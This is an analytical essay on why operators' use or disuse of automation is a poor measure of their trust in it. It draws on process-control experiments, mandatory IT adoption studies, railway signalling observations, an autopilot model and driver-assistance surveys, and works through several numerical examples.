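*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust ratings rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

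Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to these ratings. It predicted trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, along with the plant's performance and the size of any fault on the current and recent trials. Trust had inertia, in that the effect of each fault faded gradually.

Lee and Moray suggested, based on how operators responded to faults, that people weigh their trust in the automatic controllers against their confidence in their own manual control. Further experiments tested this by collecting ratings of both. According to the summary in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006), use of automatic control followed the difference between trust and self-confidence, but also depended on how much the operator had used automatic control before and on a personal bias towards automatic or manual control. Lee's (1992) dissertation,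 *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a time-series model of this sort accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers.

Those high percentages do not measure how much trust contributes. An operator who never changes the settings is easy to predict from the previous trial, whatever they think of the controllers. The personal biases also account for some of the predictive accuracy. Lee found in a replication that they corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they were more than statistical noise. In his last experiment, operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust, which fits the usual reading of frequent checks as a sign of doubt.

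*Measurement of Trust in Automation* mentions that participants in Lee and Moray's 1994 work had performance bonuses at stake. They therefore had something to lose, as the definition of trust requires.

*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. When disturbances impaired their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. This would look like deep distrust of the automatic controllers to an engineer who saw only the settings from those trials. The operators may instead have been slow to accept that they could no longer run the plant themselves.

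Not everyone leans towards manual control in this task, though. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated a different pasteuriser experiment, by Muir and Moray. Participants in the repeat used automatic control more than manual, unlike those in the original, so an investigator can't take one group's usual level of use as the neutral point for another's.

### Inertia and the point of switching

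Gao and Lee turned these findings into a model of the decision to use automation. In their model, the operator holds one belief about the automation's capability and another about their own. Trust moves gradually towards the belief about the automation, and self-confidence towards the operator's belief about themselves. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. The operator engages the automation only when preference rises above a threshold, +θ, and takes over only when it drops below −θ.

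An example shows how the threshold affects a log. Suppose that θ is 0.27 and that trust and self-confidence move halfway to the latest beliefs at each step, as Gao and Lee assumed. For simplicity, suppose also that beliefs match the facts at once and nothing varies randomly. Each new preference is then the average of the old preference and the automation's current advantage over the operator. The operator starts in automatic mode with a preference of 0.30, and the automation then develops a fault that lasts three steps.

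| Step | Automation's advantage | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.05 | Automatic |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.23 | Automatic |
| 3 | −0.40 | −0.31 | Manual |
| 4 | +0.30 | −0.01 | Manual |
| 5 | +0.30 | 0.15 | Manual |
| 6 | +0.30 | 0.22 | Manual |
| 7 | +0.30 | 0.26 | Manual |
| 8 | +0.30 | 0.28 | Automatic |

At step 2 the operator leaves the automation on despite having more confidence in themselves than in it, and at step 7 they leave it off despite trusting it more than themselves. An analyst who inferred trust from whether the automation was on would be wrong about trust at both steps.

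Gao and Lee compared the full model with data from 24 people who ran a version of the plant in four-minute trials. Every trial began in automatic, and participants could switch at any time. They tended to spend either all of a trial in automatic or none of it, which is what a threshold would produce. In one of the four experimental conditions, the model accounted for 6% of the variance with no threshold, 79% with a threshold of 0.27, and 4% with a threshold of 0.7. Simulated operators switched constantly with no threshold, and at 0.7 they never changed their initial choice.

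The fit is less impressive because Gao and Lee chose some of these values by searching for ones that matched the same data. It also provides little evidence that trust has inertia. When they removed only that inertia in the same condition, the fit fell from 79% to 77%, probably because the modeled beliefs also adjust gradually. The threshold matters much more for explaining use. The ratings provide better evidence that trust has inertia.

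The table also depends on the operator being able to see the automation recover while it is off. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance is always visible from automation that people can judge only by using it. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is performing even while ignoring its information, but people have to run a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out whether it works. An operator who stops using the second kind of automation after a fault gets no evidence that it has been repaired, so weeks of disuse may reflect one bad experience rather than repeated new judgements against the machine.

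Victor Riley, who co-wrote the standard definitions of misuse and disuse, studied the use of automation in experiments with pilots and students. Daly's *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002) cites him for the finding that low trust delays use. If so, a log that ends too early will make an operator who was slow to start using the system look like one who rejected it.

### Workload and stakes

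Daly's experiment, for a master's thesis that David Biros supervised at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, varied workload separately from trust.

Forty Air Force officers and cadets directed aircraft against an enemy in a simulator for training weapons directors, the crew members who control fighters from a radar plane. They could direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning, or accept the system's recommendations, one or several at a time. Daly told half of them that the recommendations might be unreliable because the system had been attacked. He also gave half of them about two and a half times as many aircraft as the others. Each of the four combinations had ten people, who rated their trust from 1 to 6 afterwards.

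| Condition | Mean trust | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, low workload | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning, high workload | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning, low workload | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning, high workload | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered both trust and use, and the two had a correlation of 0.68 across all 40 people. But among those who received the warning, the busier group accepted 20 percentage points more recommendations while reporting slightly less trust. The correlation alone could therefore lead someone to mistake use for a fair measure of trust.

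At low workload, the warning cut trust by 1.18 points and acceptance by about 41 percentage points, or about 34 percentage points per point of trust. An analyst who applied that rate to the busier group's extra 20 percentage points of acceptance would conclude that trust was about 0.6 points higher in that group. Trust was actually 0.16 points lower, a difference well within chance.

Daly suggests that people under pressure gave up the slower, more deliberate manual method to keep up. Workload made hardly any difference among people who had not been warned, perhaps because they were already accepting most of the recommendations. The groups were small, the participants had no experience of the job, and the difference in use between the two warned groups only just reached statistical significance.

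Later experiments suggest that the workload people feel matters more than the workload a designer sets. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, studied automation that people could choose to turn on. In her first experiment, on managing a warehouse, making the task harder did not increase use or change self-confidence, so participants may not have felt much less able to cope. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and use differed between the easiest level and the hardest. Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end of that experiment, so it is unclear whether difficulty affected use directly or through self-confidence. In the third, perceived workload influenced use, as did changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence.

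Self-confidence also varies from case to case. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, an experiment on AI advice, participants rated their confidence in their initial decision from 0 to 100. Each extra point lowered the chance that they would change the decision after seeing the advice by 0.49 percentage points. Someone who is 40 points more confident about one case than another is therefore about 20 percentage points less likely to change their decision on the first. Operators who get a run of easy cases may follow the advice less often without trusting it any less.

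The penalty for a mistake also affects whether people rely on automation. Ezer and colleagues (2008) gave 16 younger and 16 older adults a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. They measured reliance as the share of trials in which a person agreed with the aid without counting for themselves. Participants relied on the aid less as the penalty for errors increased, and younger adults adjusted more than older adults did. A difference in reliance between two age groups could therefore reflect how they respond to penalties, even if they trust the aid equally.

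### A rule for the choice

A simple expected-value rule illustrates one way these influences can combine, though it leaves out inertia and random variation. Suppose a task either succeeds or fails, and let V, the stakes, be how much more success is worth than failure. The operator believes that the automation will succeed with probability pA and that they would succeed unaided with probability pH, which represents self-confidence. Let cA be the time and effort needed to use the automation, and cH the time and effort needed to work manually. Refusing the automation carries a penalty, m, such as a reprimand.

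The operator expects to gain pA × V − cA from using the automation and pH × V − cH − m from working manually. They use the automation when it offers more, which is when

pA > pH + (cA − cH − m) ÷ V

The right-hand side is the threshold that pA has to exceed. It has the same role as "perceived risk" in Mayer and colleagues' model, but divides that risk into quantities an investigator could try to measure.

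The probability pA captures only the performance side of trust. Lee and See also base trust on process and purpose. An operator may believe that a program will hit its target 95% of the time and still object to how it does so, or suspect that the company installed it to monitor staff. Gao and Lee treat trust as partly emotional, and a probability does not capture emotion either. Even a perfect estimate of pA would therefore measure only one belief that supports trust.

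The following three cases all have stakes of 100.

| Case | pA | pH | cA | cH | m | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional aid | 0.70 | 0.85 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | Manual |
| Same aid, with a penalty for refusing | 0.70 | 0.85 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.60 | Automation |
| Trusted aid that takes effort | 0.95 | 0.93 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | Manual |

When the aid is optional, the operator expects 65 from using it (70 − 5) and 75 from working manually (85 − 10), so they work manually. The penalty lowers the manual figure to 55. The operator now uses the aid, although they trust it no more than before and still less than they trust themselves.

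Using the trusted aid is worth 83 (95 − 12), and working manually is worth 88 (93 − 5). The operator believes the aid is better at the task than they are, but its advantage of two percentage points isn't worth the extra effort. Because the threshold is 1.00 and a probability can't exceed 1, no improvement in the aid's record could persuade this operator to use it. A manager who responded to the disuse with a campaign to build trust would waste money.

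Higher stakes can increase or decrease use even when trust stays the same. Suppose the operator of the optional aid puts pA at 0.82. At stakes of 100, the threshold is 0.80, so they use the aid to save effort. At stakes of 1,000, the effort saved matters little, the threshold rises to 0.845, and they work manually. This matches what Ezer and colleagues found. But the same increase in stakes lowers the threshold for the trusted aid from 1.00 to 0.937, so its operator, who puts pA at 0.95, starts to use it.

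### What an observed choice reveals

An observed choice shows only whether trust is above or below the threshold, and the investigator usually doesn't know the threshold. In the table, the only person who uses the automation has a pA of 0.70, while someone with a pA of 0.95 doesn't use it, so ranking these people by use would put their trust in the wrong order.

Averaging many choices doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an operator's pA is 0.70 and the threshold varies from task to task, spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. The operator uses the automation on half of the tasks. Use then rises to 75%. One explanation is that pA has risen to 0.80. Another is that a busier month has added 10 units to the burden of manual work, which at stakes of 100 lowers every threshold by 0.10. Both give 75%, so no one could tell them apart from a log that recorded only use, even one with a million entries.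 Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

To recover pA, an investigator would have to know or hold constant the operator's self-confidence and the operator's own estimates of both costs, the penalty and the stakes. Timing the three mouse clicks in Daly's simulator, for example, does not show how tiresome they seem to an operator directing 20 aircraft. The investigator would also have to know which mode the operator was already using and how reluctant they were to switch, because the rule omits the inertia that Lee and Moray found.

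An investigator who knows the other quantities can estimate trust by varying one of them. For example, the investigator could raise the penalty for refusing the optional aid in steps of 5. If the operator still refuses at 10, where the threshold is 0.70, but accepts at 15, where it is 0.65, their pA must be above 0.65 and no higher than 0.70. This result depends heavily on the other estimates, because any error in self-confidence (pH) shifts the range for pA by the same amount. If pH was really 0.80 and not 0.85, pA lies between 0.60 and 0.65.

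Another approach treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states and estimates them together. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a master's thesis, did this using the behaviour and ratings of 340 participants. The researcher also had to assume how each state shows up in the data in order to label one trust and the other self-confidence. This may be a sensible way to track trust, but it depends on the ratings and the assumption as well as the recorded behaviour.

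### Whether a change in use reveals a change in trust

The log can show a change in trust without showing its level, provided everything else stays fixed. The threshold for accepting the automation then stays fixed too, so a person who used to refuse it and now accepts it must have come to trust it more. This is the best argument for behavioural indicators. Daly's comparison at low workload comes close to meeting this condition. He randomly assigned people to groups and gave them the same amount of work, and acceptance fell from 82% to 42% when he warned them about the system. The ratings confirm that trust fell as well.

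The change shows only the direction in which pA moved. A rise from 0.79 to 0.81 and a rise from 0.40 to 0.95 both cross a threshold of 0.80 and look the same in the log. Steady use also does not show that trust is steady. With the penalty in place and a threshold of 0.60, pA could fall from 0.95 to 0.61, almost to the point at which the operator stops using the system, without a single refusal appearing in the log.

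It is also harder to keep everything else fixed at work than in an experiment. Use itself may change trust. Patton mentions a suggestion by Sheridan, an early writer on trust in automation, that people who depend on something come to trust it because they want to. If a new rule forces operators to use a program and their trust then rises, a manager who sees both increases may wrongly conclude that trust led to the use.

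Using the automation less can also change self-confidence. Suppose an operator puts pA at 0.90 and pH at 0.80, with stakes of 100 and the same costs as for the optional aid. The threshold is 0.75, so they use the automation. A fault then lowers pA to 0.70, and they work manually for a month. During that month, engineers repair the fault and show the operator the results, which brings pA back to 0.90. But the month of practice has raised pH to 0.95 and the threshold to 0.90, so the operator continues to work manually. Comparing the log before and after the fault would make it look as if trust never recovered.

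## Reliance without trust when use is required

In the choice rule, a penalty for refusing was enough to make someone use an aid that they trusted less than themselves. Workplaces penalise refusal in many ways, and some make it impossible. Before reading use as trust, an investigator should therefore ask:

- Is there an off switch, and can the operator reach it?
- Does a rule or a supervisor require use?
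- Must the operator justify an override, and who takes the blame if it proves wrong?
- Could the operator still do the work by hand, in the time available and with the skills they have?

### How compulsion raises use

Some automation has no off switch, or one that only an engineer may use, and some turns itself back on at the start of every shift. The log then includes use that the operators did not choose. Suppose a plant runs for 8,000 hours a year, and its controller is locked on for 7,500 of them. In the other 500 hours the operators can choose, and they leave it on for 300. The controller is on for 97.5% of all hours but only 60% of the hours when operators have a choice, and only the 60% could be evidence about their trust.

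Operators may feel required to use a system because they know their supervisor wants them to, even if no written rule requires it. In *Technology Acceptance in a Mandatory Environment*, Al-arabiat (2014) studied how people form an intention to use a required system before it arrives, and found that supervisors had more influence on that intention when they and the employee had a better working relationship. Willingness to use the system may therefore reflect trust in the supervisor more than trust in the system. The investigator should also ask operators whether they believe they may refuse. Even if the manual calls the system optional, operators are unlikely to feel free to switch it off if the last person who did was reprimanded.

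Operators accept more outputs when they must account for overrides, even if they are all free to override. If an operator must fill in a form to reject an output but can accept it without doing anything, even a correct override takes extra time. Operators will therefore probably accept outputs they disagree with only slightly.

Operators face blame only for overrides that prove wrong, so the effect of blame depends on how sure they are of succeeding manually. The operator in the choice rule example expected 65 from using the optional aid. Working manually was worth 75 to them when they were 85% sure of succeeding, and would be worth 85 if they were 95% sure. Suppose the employer now punishes a wrong override with a penalty worth 80, and excuses anyone who followed the aid. The expected penalty is 12 at 85% confidence and 4 at 95%, which lowers the value of manual work to 63 and 81. The operator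 now follows the aid when they are 85% sure, but still overrides it when they are 95% sure.

The log would contain fewer overrides, and a larger share of them would probably be right. A manager might conclude that operators had learned when to trust the aid, although their opinion of it had not changed. If the employer blamed operators equally for wrong overrides and for accepting the aid's errors, they would have more to lose from a mistake but no added reason to accept the aid's output. If it blamed them only for accepting the aid's errors, they would have a reason to override an aid they trust.

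Operators may also be free to refuse automation but unable to manage without it. If a company installs automation and then halves the crew, the remaining operators cannot keep up the old pace by hand, even if the rules allow them to try. Skills also fade, so an operator who has not run the process by hand for five years may rightly doubt that they still can. This loss of self-confidence makes the automation the better choice even if their view of it has not improved. Daly's busier participants accepted more of the suspect recommendations without reporting more trust, even though they still had a workable manual method. An investigator can check whether manual work is feasible by finding out when someone last did the job by hand at the present volume, perhaps during an outage or a drill, and how it went.

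### A hundred operators before and after a mandate

Suppose 50 of 100 operators trust a system and 50 do not. The company first makes using the system optional and then requires it, but nobody's trust changes.

| | Optional: use it | Optional: don't | Mandated: use it | Mandated: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the system | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Don't trust it | 15 | 35 | 48 | 2 |

The phi coefficient measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. To calculate it, multiply the two counts that fit the pattern (trusters who use the system and non-trusters who don't), subtract the product of the two that don't fit, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

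optional use: (45 × 35 − 5 × 15) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 1,500 ÷ 2,449 = 0.61

mandated use: (50 × 2 − 0 × 48) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 98 × 2) = 100 ÷ 700 = 0.14

When use is optional, 45 of the 60 users (75%) trust the system. Under the mandate, 50 of the 98 users (51%) do. Without knowing whether an operator uses the system, an investigator would put the probability of trust at 50%, so under the mandate, evidence of use adds almost no information about trust. Yet use has risen from 60% to 98%, and a manager could present that increase as a large gain in operators' trust.

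The result doesn't depend on half of the operators trusting the system. Operators who trust it are three times as likely to use it as those who don't when use is optional (90% against 30%), but only 1.04 times as likely when use is mandated (100% against 96%). If 80% of the operators trusted the system, learning that one of them uses it would raise the probability that this operator trusts it from 80% to 92% when use is optional, but only to 81% when it is mandated.

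With 50 trusters and 98 users, phi can't exceed 0.14, and it reaches that maximum here because both of the people who refuse are non-trusters. A weak correlation under a mandate therefore doesn't show that trust has stopped mattering to operators, because use hardly varies and trust has almost no variation to explain.

Refusal, however, may be more informative when use is required. In the example, 35 of 40 non-users distrust the system when use is optional, and both non-users distrust it under the mandate. Someone who accepts a reprimand to avoid a system presumably has a strong reason. But two people are too few to support an estimate, and the reason may be something other than distrust, such as a broken terminal.

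### Research on required technology in organisations

Information systems researchers met the same problem with office software. Their standard account, the technology acceptance model, explains people's intention to use a technology mainly by how useful and easy to use they find it. Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, objected that most of the supporting research came from settings where use was voluntary. They tested such models in a field study in banking, where people had to use the system to keep and perform their jobs, and found that the relationships among the model's variables differed from those in voluntary settings.

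Three of the same researchers, Massey, Montoya-Weiss and Brown (1997), had described a similar setting in *Managing Change in Mandatory Adoption Situations*. They studied a company that had acquired nearly 30 banks in a decade and was converting each of them to common hardware and software. They interviewed staff and sent a survey to about 2,000 employees at 20 banks. Their model aimed to explain employees' attitudes towards using the technology and the benefits they saw in the change. These outcomes were sensible choices because everyone at a converted bank uses the new system, so counting users would not distinguish contented employees from resentful ones.

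Venkatesh and Davis (2000) followed 156 people at four organisations, each introducing a different system. Two of the systems were voluntary and two were mandatory. They extended the technology acceptance model to include social influence, such as pressure from other people to use a system, and judgements about what the system does for one's work. Social influence matters when inferring trust, because social pressure can lead people to intend to use a system without having a good opinion of it.

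A difference between the voluntary and mandatory groups could also come from the small samples, which averaged about 39 people per organisation, or from the different products and workplaces.

Attitudes can also change while use remains mandatory. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* surveyed stockbrokers on the floor of the Nigerian Stock Exchange twice over four years. The brokers had to use the technology throughout, and their perception of it grew more negative. The study had no comparison group of brokers who were free to refuse, so it can't establish that the mandate caused the decline, but it is evidence against assuming that people come to like what they have to use.

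*Organisational influences on attitudes in mandatory system use environments* followed a required system at a multi-bank holding company. Pressure from others, commitment by top management and the expected benefits to the organisation each influenced users' attitudes at different times, depending on how much direct experience users had. A favourable attitude may therefore rest on management's promises before launch, but on what the system has done a year later.

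None of this research measured trust in automation itself, and banking software differs from a controller that can ruin a batch. An attitude towards using a system is also broader than trust, since it can include boredom or dislike of the screen layout. *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, a review, concludes that where use is mandatory, neither use nor the intention to use fully represents how people feel about the system, and this is the conclusion that applies to automation as well.

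### What can still vary under a mandate

An employer can require operators to run a system but can't as easily dictate how they run it. Their doubts may show in how closely they watch the system, whether they repeat its calculations by hand, and whether they override particular outputs. The 12% override rate in the manager's log could therefore carry some information about trust even if the program were compulsory, provided that operators were free to reject its recommendations.

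Operators can also work around a system they are required to use. Someone who must leave a temperature controller in automatic might narrow its permitted range to a single degree and adjust that range by hand all night. The log would still record eight hours of automatic control. Bhattacherjee, Davis and Connolly (2018), in *User Response to Mandatory IT Use*, note that compelled use often leads to dissatisfaction, low morale and resistance, and can lower productivity and work quality. An investigator who sees full use and falling output should look for workarounds.

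Observing who double-checks the system's output could recover much of the information about trust that the mandate removed in the 100-operator example. Suppose that, of the 98 people who now use the system, 10 of the 50 trusters and 36 of the 48 non-trusters double-check its output. Then 78% of those who check (36 of 46) are non-trusters, and 77% of those who don't (40 of 52) are trusters. The phi coefficient between trusting the system and not checking it is 0.55, nearly as high as the 0.61 for optional use.

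Real behaviour may not divide so neatly. Most logs don't record glances or mental arithmetic, so someone usually has to watch the operators at work.

### Railway signallers and automated route setting

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced signallers at four British railway signalling centres. The signallers worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains get priority. ARS is not strictly mandatory, since a signaller can switch it off, disable it over one section of track, or set a route before it does. Signallers rarely switch it off entirely except in extreme disruption, and they were using it in 23 of the 24 sessions observed. But they often step in to force or prevent a particular decision.

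Each session lasted 90 minutes, from 4:30 to 6 p.m. Every five seconds the observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling, a category Balfe and colleagues called quiet time. In a test of the method, two observers agreed on 80% of the codes. The 21 signallers, three of whom took part twice, also rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS, the last of which was "I trust ARS".

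Overall trust was neutral, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted the automatic route setting (ARS) system. Most considered it less competent than themselves. All the signallers agreed that it performs well in normal running, but many strongly disagreed that it does during disruption. Someone with only an on/off log would have seen ARS in use in 96% of sessions and might have inferred more trust than the signallers reported.

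To test whether how people used the automation was more informative, Balfe and colleagues compared people who had worked at the same workstation at the same time of day, with the same timetabled traffic. They rated each person low, medium or high on each behaviour relative to others at that workstation. Removing repeat sessions and two sessions with serious disruption left 19 people. They then compared the questionnaire answers of the low and high groups.

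| Behaviour | Average share of time | Range | Statements on which low and high groups differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% | None of 19 |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% | 7 of 19, including "I trust ARS" |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4–66% | 2 of 19 |

Signallers who intervened less reported more trust. With 19 statements and the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one significant difference per behaviour, so seven differences are hard to dismiss, but two are weak evidence. Answers to different statements are related, however, so the seven differences are not independent findings. The gap in overall trust was large, at about 1.4 standard deviations, but this estimate comes from 8 people who intervened little and 5 who intervened a lot. The true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to more than 2.5 standard deviations.

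The two groups differed more clearly in their ratings of understanding than in their ratings of competence. The low intervention group was more likely to agree that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical work than the reliability and competence that laboratory studies emphasise. One reason for caution is that everyone agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, so responses to that statement could not show a difference between the groups, however much competence matters.

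The direction of cause is also uncertain. ARS doesn't indicate in advance which route it will set, so a signaller who can't predict its choice may set the route themselves to avoid finding out too late. This could reflect caution about missing information as much as low trust. The signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, although it doesn't. They may have been expressing a generally favourable opinion of ARS, which could also partly explain some of the other differences.

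Even intervention varied for reasons that no one identified. One signaller intervened far more in one session than in another, although both were at the same workstation and reportedly ran smoothly. Another signaller intervened almost the same amount in both sessions. A single 90-minute session is therefore an unreliable basis for judging how much one person trusts a system, even if the average difference between groups is real.

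### Whether these signs are free of compulsion

Monitoring can be a poor sign of trust when the job requires it. Balfe and colleagues expected signallers with less trust to monitor more, and found no difference. The groups were small, so the study could have missed one. But monitoring ARS is also part of a signaller's job. All of the signallers did it routinely, and none left the workstation for as long as three minutes. If duty determines most of the monitoring, trust can have little effect on it, just as trust could have little effect on use in the 100-operator example.

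Quiet time depended mostly on finding someone to talk to, and conversations with the researcher counted towards it. A signaller alone in a corner of the room would have had less quiet time than a sociable colleague who trusted ARS equally. Some signallers may also have worked more diligently than usual because a stranger was recording them every five seconds.

Employers can make checking compulsory too. If the company in the 100-operator example required everyone to double-check and everyone obeyed, checking would be as poor an indicator of trust as use is. Some jobs also put pressure on people to override, since a reviewer whose employer counts the errors they catch has a reason to find some even if they trust the system. Workarounds are a poor indicator as well. People hide them when the rules forbid them, so a low count may reflect fear of discovery, and people who trust a system may still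 work around an awkward screen.

When a procedure sets a minimum number of checks, the investigator can look at how many more operators do. If they must check 20 of every 100 outputs, an operator who checks 22 does 2 extra checks, and one who checks 60 does 40. Doing more extra checks suggests more doubt about the automation, unless the operator is doing them because of an upcoming audit.

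## Disuse without distrust when use is optional

When use is optional, operators leave off some systems that they trust. They may not know that a function exists, or may find that starting it takes longer than doing the job by hand. A manager may feel safer inferring distrust in this setting, because non-use reflects operators' own wishes more than it does under a mandate. An investigator can check for other reasons before blaming distrust.

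| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did the person know that the function existed and was available at the time? | Ask them to find it, and check the record of outages |
| Was it off when they received it? | Factory or installation settings |
| What did it cost to engage and supervise? | Time both on real tasks, including interruptions |
| Could they do the task as well themselves? | Results of their unaided work on similar cases |
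| Did they want to keep the skill or the control? | Whether they practise on easy cases, or accept the system once they can adjust its output |
| Was it merely annoying? | Whether a quieter or rarer alert brings it back into use |

### Kirlik's unused autopilot

In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kirlik (1991; journal version 1993) analysed an autopilot that worked properly but that some people were probably right to ignore. Participants flew a simulated scout helicopter in search of cargo and enemy craft, and commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. Five participants worked alone. They couldn't steer while typing, and an unattended scout coasted to a stop. The experimenters expected them to engage the autopilot before each typing session and take back control afterwards.

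None of the five did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot when they were typing than when they weren't.

The autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds to engage because the operator first had to mark a destination on a map, and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Kirlik compares this to having to write a program before multiplying 28 by 34 on a computer, when the multiplication itself is extremely fast. In emergency sessions, any delay made the operator more likely to lose a helicopter for the rest of the mission. The autopilot also flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and burned more fuel.

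To find the best strategy, Kirlik used a Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions in situations that follow one another at random. His model has four situations (manual or autopilot, with or without typing to do) and two actions (select manual, select autopilot). The autopilot earns 1 point per second whether or not the operator is typing. Manual flight earns M points per second, but nothing during typing. Engaging the autopilot takes T seconds, and each second by which this delays a typing session costs P points. Kirlik set the average typing session at 10 seconds, the average gap between sessions at 40 seconds, and the time to disengage at 1 second. If that last second earns nothing, the long-run averages in points per second are:

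always autopilot = 1

always manual = 40M ÷ 50 = 0.8M

autopilot only while typing = (40M + 10 − P × T) ÷ (51 + T)

For an operator who flies 1.4 times as well as the autopilot (M = 1.4), they come to the following.

| T | P | Always autopilot | Always manual | Autopilot only while typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| 8 seconds | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 second | 5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
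| 8 seconds | 5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.44 |

The strategy the designers intended is the best of the three if the autopilot takes one second to engage. If it takes 8 seconds, which is roughly the real figure, the strategy gains nothing even when typing can wait, and it is by far the worst of the three when typing is urgent.

The remaining choice, between always and never using the autopilot, depends on skill. At M = 1.2, always flying by hand earns 0.96, so the operator should leave the autopilot on throughout. At M = 1.4, they should never use it. A small difference in flying ability therefore moves the best rate of use from 100% to 0%. Trust plays no part, because the model has no term for trust and its autopilot never fails.

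Kirlik concluded that the three participants who kept to one mode may have acted appropriately. He suspected that the other two took manual control near cargo and the home base, where the map cursor was too coarse to mark an exact destination. He built the model after seeing the behaviour, though, and couldn't measure P precisely. He claimed only that people who had adapted well to the task would behave as if they had reasoned this way, not that the participants actually did.

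### Misjudging the aid and refusing it knowingly

The participant who flew by hand may not have made a mistake. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish three reasons why people do sometimes choose the worse option. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise that they have both an automated and a manual option. In an appraisal error, they misjudge how good one or both options are. In an action error, they knowingly choose the option with the lower expected outcome. In 2007, using a target detection task, the same three researchers separated appraisal errors from what they now called intent errors, where the operator knows that the aid is better and still doesn't use it.

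Only some appraisal errors involve low trust. Suppose a machine errs on 5% of cases and its operators err on 10%. An investigator asks 100 operators to estimate both rates, and 60 of them then decline to use the machine. Of those 60, 25 had thought themselves more accurate and 35 had thought the machine more accurate. The 25 made appraisal errors, but one of them may have estimated the machine's error rate almost correctly, at 6%, and gone wrong through overconfidence, by estimating their own at 3%.

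The other 35 made intent errors, and they would learn nothing new from a published record of the machine's performance. Some may distrust the machine's purpose. Others may value something besides accuracy, like a pilot who flies by hand on a clear day to stay in practice. The pilot's choice is an error only if we judge it solely by the result of that flight.

Pride is another possible motive. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, proposed that people become less willing to use automation the more they have invested in their unaided performance. They called this a John Henry effect, after the steel driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The effect is easier to look for when the aid is never wrong, because an operator who knows this has no reason to refuse it on grounds of accuracy. Cornelius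 (2025), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, used such an aid in a simulation of soldiers' decisions to fire, and varied how many credit points participants could earn by deciding correctly.

### Driver assistance in real cars

The largest counts of whether people leave optional automation switched on come from cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by auto insurers, sends observers to dealers' service centres to check the settings of customers' cars. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports its newest count, which covered 2,384 cars from six manufacturers around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. The count included only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

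| Feature | Cars with the feature | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 2,384 | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 1,214 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 763 | 14% |

The visual and audible speed warnings are the most useful comparison for studying trust. Both depend on the same reading of the speed limit, so a driver who thinks the reading is wrong has a reason to turn off both. The visual warning was on in 90% of the Volvos, but the audible warning was on in only 15% of the Volvos that offered it. Dislike of the noise would explain that gap more easily than doubts about accuracy.

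Factory settings can also explain some disuse, and a setting that no one has changed is weak evidence of the owner's attitude. Lane systems were on in 99% of the Mazdas, but visual speed warnings were on in only 22%. It is unlikely that owners trusted the manufacturer's cameras to find the lane but not to read a sign. According to the one Mazda manual that Cox and colleagues cite, the speed warning is off by default. Honda's manuals give "on" as the default for three of the five versions in the study, and 78% of the Hondas had the warning on. In a 2016 count reported in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) also found most optional settings at their factory defaults.

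Whether a system stays on also depends on how easily the driver can turn it off. Lane systems were on in 93% of the cars where drivers had to go through a settings menu to turn them off and 81% of those with an off button. After Cox and colleagues adjusted for manufacturer, age of car and other differences, systems with a menu were still 15% more likely to be on.

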